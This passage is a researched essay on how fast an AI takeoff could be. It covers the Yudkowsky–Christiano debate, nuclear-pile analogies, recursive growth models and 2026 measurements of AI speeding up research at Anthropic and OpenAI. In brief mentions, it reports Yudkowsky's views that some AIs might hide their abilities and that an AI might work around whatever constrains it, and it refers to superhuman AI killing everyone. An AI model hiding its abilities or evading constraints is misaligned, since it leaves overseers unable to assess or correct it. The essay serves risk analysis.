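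More recent critics start from what AI systems already do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release new versions only moderately faster. He expects AI research to speed up only moderately too, because people will still do the work that is hard to specify as a task. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. These are better reasons to expect a slow takeoff than the seventy years of slow research, because they concern the feedback itself. But the facts behind them could change within a few years as AI systems' abilities do.

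### The chain-reaction reply

Yudkowsky's main answer to the first argument comes from physics:

1. A feedback process dies out below a threshold and sustains itself above it.
2. People can approach the threshold slowly, in small and similar steps.
3. AI research may have such a threshold, at the point where each improvement made by AI systems leads to at least one more.
4. So slow progress before that point is not evidence that progress after it will be slow.

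*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* illustrates this with Fermi's reactor in Chicago. The 57th layer of graphite and uranium was much like the 56th, but it would have been a dangerous mistake to assume that the pile would therefore behave much as before.

In the same post, Yudkowsky called the analogy to AI "inexact". The same event repeats in a nuclear pile, so physicists can calculate the growth rate. An AI can't apply the same improvement to the same piece of code twice, so it has to find a new one each time. Because no two discoveries are alike, it is also hard to count how many lead to another. He suggested that, at a broad enough level, one might still ask what an AI's average multiplication factor was.

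Readers soon disagreed about whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's position was closer to Fermi's. One thought the story favoured Hanson, because Fermi trusted a detailed model and was right, while Yudkowsky was warning people not to trust models. Another answered that Fermi's model described a physical mechanism and made predictions he could check, whereas Hanson had only fitted a rough trend to a few historical events. This reader added that Yudkowsky hadn't produced a model with numbers either, so his story showed only that a sudden takeoff was plausible.

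Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the reactor example again in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that AI progress looks smooth by some measures, but point out that k also rises smoothly as the pile grows. Their main evidence that intelligence has thresholds is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Only humans have been to the moon, though a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger.

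By their own figures, though, AI models have grown far more than that. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is about five fourfold increases, and none of them made a difference like the one between chimpanzees and humans. So size alone doesn't seem to be what matters, unless the important increase is still to come. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where the thresholds are, whereas in Chicago Fermi could work out from his neutron counts roughly how many layers were left.

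They also say that their central claim, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on takeoff speed. They think thresholds add urgency, because people who wait until AI is clearly ahead of them may have little time left to respond.

The reactor is a counterexample to the claim that slow research always means slow dynamics, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to behave the same way. Someone who thought the chance of a fast takeoff was 10% could learn the reactor's history and reasonably keep that estimate.

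### Grace's correction

The example of nuclear weapons makes a fast takeoff seem more likely than the argument justifies, because people easily confuse two kinds of suddenness. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes the change in a single nuclear pile, which goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as its builders add material, from the jump in the power of explosives when nuclear weapons appeared.

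Yudkowsky's analogy concerns only the nuclear pile. It compares adding uranium to adding intelligence, and the start of a chain reaction to the start of self-improvement. Explosive power jumped because the energy source changed from chemical to nuclear, with nothing in between. Chain reactions were not new, since older explosives also used them. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the step from chemical to nuclear energy.

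She considers a possible link between the two. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and this threshold may have made the jump in power larger by preventing anyone from building weak nuclear weapons first. But nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually over those years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of ordinary progress each year, so the threshold explains very little of the jump.

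Remembering only that nuclear weapons arrived suddenly and that someone compared them to AI is not a good reason to expect AI to arrive suddenly. But the pile is still a good example of how feedback behaves near a threshold.

### Would a weaker version come first?

Paul Christiano accepts that AI will speed up AI research and that growth will eventually become extremely fast. But in 2018 he argued against a fast takeoff because a weaker version of a technology nearly always comes first. Before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and that will already have large effects. He expects the world economy to double within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling currently takes about 25 years. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

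In an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that an almost critical pile had existed before the critical one ("Yes, one hour earlier"), but it hadn't produced any useful power. He thought Christiano was assuming that "before" meant years before, when it might mean days. A process with a multiplication factor of 0.999 dies out, while one with a factor of 1.001 keeps growing, even though the factors are almost the same.

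The history of the pile supports both of them. In September 1941 Fermi's test assembly at Columbia had a k of 0.87, so weaker versions existed for more than a year before the reactor ran. They were nearly useless as sources of power, as Yudkowsky says, but their neutron counts rose as the threshold approached, which made them very useful as warnings. An almost critical version exists for longer when m rises more slowly, and in Chicago people controlled how quickly it rose. The last step took hours because Fermi chose to take it slowly.

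Growth also does not become fast as soon as m passes 1. At m = 1.001, if one round of AI research took a week, a doubling would take about 13 years. The comparison between 0.999 and 1.001 does not show how far m would rise above 1 or how short each round would become.

Alexander had trouble applying the idea of a threshold to AI, because neutrons escape from a pile but an AI doesn't lose the improvements it makes. Any AI that can keep finding improvements is in some sense already past the threshold, and its speed of progress depends on how long each one takes to find. He imagined an immortal Elon Musk who could edit his own brain and needed a year to gain his first IQ point. The second might take less time, because he would be slightly smarter, or more, because he would already have found the easiest improvement. Whether he became superintelligent in a decade or a million years would depend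 on which effect was stronger.

Alexander also thought AI could do part of the work of research before it could do all of it, as interns do in a brilliant professor's laboratory. For Yudkowsky to be right, AI would have to help a little, then make no further gains for a long stretch of development, and then suddenly do everything. Alexander wanted specific evidence for such a gap.

Events have favoured Christiano on this point. AI systems that were mediocre at helping with AI research have existed for several years, far longer than an hour or a month, and they have taken over more of the work as they improved. His economic forecast is still undecided. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, and Yudkowsky expected it to stay on trend until a superhuman AI abruptly ended that. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep weaker systems out of much of the economy, and that some AIs might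 hide their abilities.

Yudkowsky also returned to the example of chimpanzees, which have most of what a human brain has but don't have spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so small changes could still bring large gains in it. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and will normally make such gains as soon as they can. This seems right for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but it is less reassuring about abilities that nobody is testing for.

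Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find any prediction about the next few years on which they disagreed. Christiano expected steady growth that would eventually become very fast, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by a sudden catastrophe, so the futures they expected look much the same until the catastrophe.

### Could slow research make a takeoff faster?

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg turned the first argument around in a 2010 paper on what they called a software-limited singularity. Nick Bostrom included a similar idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It can be put like this:

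1. Human-level AI is waiting for software that nobody yet knows how to write.
2. While researchers look for it, computing power becomes cheaper and more plentiful.
3. Once they find it, the software can run on all that computing power almost at once.
4. So the longer the search takes, the faster the takeoff will be.

Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and that by some date running a human-level AI would cost as much as employing a person. If the software is ready then, a company can replace each researcher with one AI. If the software comes twenty years later, the company can run about a thousand AIs for the same money. CeSIA calls this accumulated computing power a hardware overhang.

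The first premise is doubtful if it means that one big idea is missing. Bostrom suggested that if a single key insight eluded programmers for a long time, finding it might make AI leap from below human level to far above it. Critics replied that sixty years of slow but steady progress didn't look like a search for one insight, and that human intelligence is too complicated for one insight to explain. Hanson's thousands of small insights also count against a single missing idea. Each small advance lets researchers make better use of the computers they already have, so less untapped computing power remains when the last advance arrives.

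The same slow history can support opposite conclusions. If research was slow because one essential piece was missing, as the neutron was before 1932, a large stock may have built up in the meantime. If it was slow because there were thousands of pieces to find, researchers have been drawing on the stock all along. We can tell these cases apart by the pattern of the search, not its length, and AI's record looks more like the second.

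The third premise has also become weaker since 2010. AI projects then used a tiny share of the world's computers, so a breakthrough could have spread to many more machines. Critics of Bostrom already doubted that researchers with a promising system would leave cheap computing power unused. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their conversation on a hypothetical world where investors put hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars into AI. Christiano expected fewer surprises like AlphaGo in that world, because more people would be looking for each improvement. Investment has since reached that level, and the leading AI companies use nearly all the chips they can get.

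Some of the stock remains in other forms. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the company can run a great many copies on the same machines. A company could also move chips from serving customers to doing research. If research had been using a quarter of the chips, moving the rest would quadruple its share, which is two doublings.

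The largest remaining stock may be inefficiency, since even fully used chips can accomplish much less than they would with better software. A discovery that let each AI system run on a tenth of the computing power would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in chips. Nobody knows how many such discoveries remain. Unlike idle computers, this stock doesn't grow just because time passes, so it is no reason to think that a later takeoff would be faster. But it does mean that a shortage of spare chips wouldn't by itself keep a takeoff slow.

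## What changes when the fast process is research itself?

Nobody could have worked out the speed of a bomb, an epidemic or a worm from the pace of physics, medicine or computer science, because the fast process in each case was not research. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the comparison breaks down, because the step that repeats is then AI research itself. In one generation, researchers have an idea, test it, build a better system and use that system to find the next idea. People have been repeating much the same loop since the 1950s, so the history of AI research is partly a measurement of the loop's speed.

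The mathematician I. J. Good based his 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" on this. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them, or some other input to research may run short.

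The argument from seventy years of slow research is therefore stronger for AI than it would have been for fission. But human researchers set the pace of that research. Although the problems would be just as hard if AI systems did the work, much else would change.

### A loop that changes its own multiplication factor

Fermi's team set the k of their pile from outside, by adding layers and moving rods, and the number of neutrons in the pile didn't affect it. But an AI system that improved itself would change its own ability to make the next improvement.

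Yudkowsky, who had already called the pile an inexact analogy, pointed out another difference in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A heap of uranium won't push out a cadmium rod that someone has inserted, but an AI system might look for a way around whatever was holding it back, as a company does when a supplier fails to deliver.

Other fast processes, such as epidemics and the Chernobyl reaction, also change their own multiplication factor to some extent, but scientists can calculate those effects. With AI, as in Alexander's example of the self-editing Elon Musk, nobody knows whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder to find. A formula with a constant m can't represent either case, so most researchers who study the question use a model in which the growth rate depends on the level already reached.

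### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. A is the level of the technology, and L is the amount of research labour. The rate of improvement is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and has nothing to do with the β in the epidemic model. With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, percentage growth slows down as A rises. In Jones's model a growing population makes up for this.

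AI could make up for it much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as L = C × A, where C is a fixed amount of computing power. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

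Everything except A is now constant, so the rate of improvement is proportional to A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. The extra λ is the feedback from having more AI researchers, while β lowers r. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec used the same step decades earlier.

In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

| r | Time for each doubling | What happens to growth |
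|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | Progress continues, but its percentage rate falls |
| 1 | Same as the last | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter than the last | Growth accelerates |
| 2 | Half as long as the last | Growth accelerates faster |

When r is above 1, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A doubles infinitely many times in a finite period. A therefore becomes infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

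The threshold at r = 1 is different from the one at m = 1. A chain reaction with a constant m above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so even an atomic bomb has an r of only 1 until it starts to blow itself apart. An AI takeoff with r above 1 would start much more slowly than a bomb, but each doubling would take less time than the last.

Some papers use r for a different quantity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as λ/β. This r and Ord's both exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but their values can differ a good deal. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and Chan and colleagues' is 2.

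Chan and colleagues work through an example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of published estimates from three areas of AI research. Because β is so close to 1, both definitions give an r of 1.39. They assume that the first doubling takes four and a half months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the formula held forever, A would become infinite less than two months after that.

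A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, and the usual model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. One possible explanation is that computing power was growing along with the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues warn could make estimates of r too high. If λ is really 1 and the ratio λ/β is the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The ratio is uncertain too. In two of the three areas, its range of plausible values extends below 1, where growth would slow down instead. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which is a fair reading of such estimates if it is taken as a possibility rather than a prediction.

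### What slow progress can say about r

The history of research is useful for estimating λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Suppose two fields each double the efficiency of their technology every ten years. In the first, research effort doubles every twenty years, so the ratio is 2. In the second, it doubles every five years, so the ratio is 0.5. Although both fields have progressed equally slowly, the model predicts that if AI systems took over all the research, progress would accelerate in the first field and slow down in the second.

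So the fact that AI research has taken seventy years doesn't favour either side until we know how fast the effort was growing. A field can be slow because a few people are working on it with poor equipment, or because even a rapidly growing effort achieves little. Only the second is a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

### More AI researchers or better ones

The model assumes that a company can get more research done by running more copies of the same AI system. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent, so he treats the labour model as something of a lower limit on what might happen.

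Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that running more copies of an AI is a poor substitute for greater ability. If numbers could fully make up for ability, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research each unit of computing power produces, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

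In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI efficiency and capability both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their own tasks faster and faster while people struggle to keep up with the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Tadepalli ran simulations with a range of plausible values, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them.

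The tasks left to people hold research back less if more work on other tasks can make up for them. If it can't, an AI that does 90% of the tasks can speed up research at most tenfold, which is the limit Thorstad relied on. The limit at 90% is about 370-fold with the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* treats the strength of these bottlenecks as one of three main quantities, along with the share of tasks AI does and how productive it is at them. Chan and colleagues say there is no data on how strongly the remaining human tasks would hold back AI research. This is a serious gap because a tenfold limit and a 370-fold limit would lead to very different takeoffs.

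Bottlenecks could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each of which uses half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing power needed for that step by a factor of a hundred, the total falls by slightly less than half. Progress looks explosive for a while and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other step as well.

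### Why generation time matters

These equations treat progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped with the next. In practice, a better system can't do any research until it is finished. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. The steps in AI research can last months or years.

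Ord therefore models improvement as a series of rounds, each with its own generation time, at the end of which A rises by some finite amount. If no round can take less than three months, at most forty fit into ten years. Forty finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is. A can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. Ord proves that this requires two things:

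- the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time;
- the gains from all the rounds must add up to more than any finite number.

Doing very well on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Generation time also has to shrink fast enough, not just towards zero. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, though it takes about 12,000 rounds to pass ten years. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total never passes two years.

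In 1985, Solomonoff, who had been at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, described an example of the second kind. Suppose AI systems do the work of making computers faster, and run on those computers. Each time computers double in speed, the AI systems also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after four years.

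Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips:

| Doublings | Increase in speed | Time with no floor | Time with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 16-fold | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32-fold | 3.9 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 34 hours short of 4 years | 5.25 years |
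| 20 | About a million-fold | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 7.75 years |

The floor makes no difference until the fifth doubling. After that, speed with the floor grows sixteenfold a year and never becomes infinite. An observer three years in could not tell from the record which case was happening.

A floor on generation time doesn't by itself limit how much A can grow in each round. In the example, A doubles every round, but each round could instead multiply A by more than the last. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². Over five rounds, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which takes fifteen months at three months a round. Ord's proof rules out an infinite A in this case, but it doesn't rule out this three-million-fold increase.

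Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use these models assume that the models stop being accurate before the singularity. Some measures could become infinite harmlessly. For example, if a machine stopped making mistakes, its average time between mistakes would be infinite, but this would only mean that its reliability had reached 100%.

The analysis is more useful for predicting how acceleration would end. Ord thinks it plausible that each round would multiply A by about the same factor. Growth would then start out exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI systems shortened the rounds, and settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter. Eventually A would level off as it approached some other limit. If this is right, the minimum length of a round of AI research is the most important thing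 to know about a takeoff.

It also means that acceleration is weak evidence about where growth is heading. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard model would conclude that r was above 1 and that a singularity was coming. But if monthly growth kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would never become infinite.

### What could set the floor?

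The shortest possible round depends on what AI systems are improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops and gives rough odds that each would accelerate on its own after full automation, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war:

| What AI improves | Main delay | Length of delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 3 months | 50% |
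| Chip technology | Updating factories and making the new chips | Many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years | 80% |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it relies least on new ideas. If robots can build factories and more robots, doubling their number doubles their output, even if nobody invents anything. But a takeoff that needed this loop would start much more slowly.

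Yudkowsky borrowed the reactor term "prompt critical" for an AI that could improve itself without waiting for new chip factories. The question is whether the software loop is strong enough on its own, or whether progress has to wait for one of the slower loops.

Some software rounds are far shorter than three months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But Ord expects that a system that redesigned only its scaffold would quickly run out of improvements, because the model inside would stay the same. So the floor probably depends on slower steps, especially training.

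Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of this wait by continuing to improve a model they have already trained, or they can shorten the run with better algorithms. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a ninety-day run takes nine days. But a company that uses all the added efficiency to finish sooner gets a model no more capable than the old one, so it has to choose between shorter runs and larger improvements in capability.

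In a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson tried to estimate the total delay. If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining roughly triples the length of a software explosion, which then lasts more than ten months unless the assumptions are extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time, and the explosion lasts more than seven months. On these figures, retraining rules out a takeoff within days but not one within a year.

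Some research also has to happen in order, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. λ doesn't fully capture this, because even if λ is only 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and adding more always helps. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a limit on how much research can run in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that this adds another parameter to the usual model, so past growth rates are no longer enough to tell whether the feedback would explode. Such a limit would matter most in a takeoff, when the number of AI researchers might rise far beyond the range in the historical data.

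### The dispute over computing power

AI companies may soon have far more automated researchers than they can supply with experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about half a million tokens on each research task of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than current systems, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers at that rate, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ as researchers.

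All those AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million with the same computing power for experiments, each researcher would have a ten-thousandth as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already took up about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest.

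Whether this would stop an explosion depends largely on how big the experiments have to be. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question in 2025. As Chan and colleagues report, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also make the largest models more powerful, and the experiments would have to keep up with those models.

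Researchers who rely on small experiments might miss some of the most valuable improvements. Hans Gundlach and co-authors estimated that better algorithms made the initial training of large models about 2.5 times as efficient each year, but that of small models only 1.5 times. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. AI researchers might find better ways to do this, and would have a strong reason to look if chips were scarce.

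The historical record can't settle the matter, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so nobody has seen what happens when the number of researchers rises sharply and the number of chips doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive with human researchers, but cheaper if AI systems supplied the extra labour. We would learn more from such an experiment than from further analysis of old data, because it would vary labour and computing power independently, and in the past they have always grown together.

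Data could be another bottleneck. Companies now pay human experts to produce examples for models to learn from, an approach that will stop working once the models are better than the experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that this will slow an explosion but not stop it, because AI systems can also learn by trial and error. That works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work, so progress there could lag far behind progress in AI research.

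### A tenfold speed-up without an explosion

Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if growth never accelerates beyond an initial jump. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, safety researchers, company boards and governments would have a tenth of the time to deal with each advance, unless AI sped up their work as well. A company's three-month lead over its rivals would equal thirty months of progress at the old pace.

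Whether a tenfold speed-up counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time. A tenfold speed-up doesn't meet that definition, and on Ord's analysis hardly anything would. Chan and colleagues use the term for any dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which includes a tenfold speed-up. Two people can therefore expect the same thing to happen but disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

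The speed-up could still be dangerous if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and full automation makes research ten times as fast at first. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, but it returns to its old percentage rate only after A has risen 100,000-fold. If A was doubling every four and a half months before automation, that rise takes about two and a half years, compared with more than six at the old rate.

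## How fast is the feedback loop in AI research now?

By late 2026, researchers had measured, from inside two of the leading AI companies, how fast AI was improving and how much of the research AI systems were doing. The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on the returns to extra research effort and the length of each round of improvement, but there is much less evidence about either.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

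METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, carried out the most detailed study. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

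Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's estimates from this index under different assumptions. The last row of the table comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, where dprkay redrew METR's graph to allow for a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models.

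| Analysis | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's models, with a separate jump for Mythos | 1.63 times |

In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken 1.9 years at the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

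METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the speed-up is 0.9 and AI accounts for 0.72 of it, which is 38% of total progress. On these figures, most of Anthropic's progress would still be happening without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

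The public data allow a different explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to do much research, so AI help is an unlikely cause. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024 but sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have begun training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that progress on three measures of AI capability sped up when reasoning models arrived, mostly in programming and mathematics.

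This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because OpenAI's earlier speed-up raises the baseline against which recent progress is measured. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It is harder to explain why Anthropic's progress has stayed fast, but OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, so a lasting speed-up doesn't show that AI is responsible. METR saw far more evidence than nostalgebraist did, so its conclusion deserves more weight than the public graph alone would justify, but less than a result that others could check.

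### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR also tests public models on tasks of different lengths. For most tasks, it measures length by paying skilled people to do them and recording how long they take. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI system can work by itself. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

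Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. METR (2026) puts the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

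These figures depend on knowing how long people take, which is expensive to find out for long tasks. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by just over four months.

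Time horizons are therefore good evidence that progress is fast, but they don't measure feedback. They were already growing exponentially when AI did almost none of the research. The later speed-up could have come from AI help, reasoning models or greater spending, and we can't tell which from the trend alone.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the better it predicts, the lower its loss. OpenAI has published figures for this loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The usual relation between loss and computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

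OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could have benefited from two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power at the same time. Nine months at the new pace lowers the loss by about 0.12, as much as five years at the old pace. That is more than two years of backlog would produce at the old pace, but the old pace includes the two bad years, so it is a poor measure of what OpenAI would normally have achieved. Catching up could explain much of the acceleration, and if it does, the pace should drop once the backlog is gone.

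Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has broken its trend while two broad indices of capability have not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work.

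### How much of the research AI can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without help. It estimates that in October they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs but a 75% failure rate for the code that runs finished models.

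If AI did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 54% as long, a speed-up of 1.85 times. That is close to METR's figure for Anthropic, probably by coincidence. The 46% covers only tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over. It could have risen partly because researchers learned which tasks suit the agents. It could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers began giving them harder work.

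Activity is an even less direct measure of progress. In September, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this counts running time, not discoveries or better models. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI says it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its activity figures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

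One likely bottleneck is work that nobody can score automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although some researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

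Choosing experiments also takes judgement, and AI has done better at that. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

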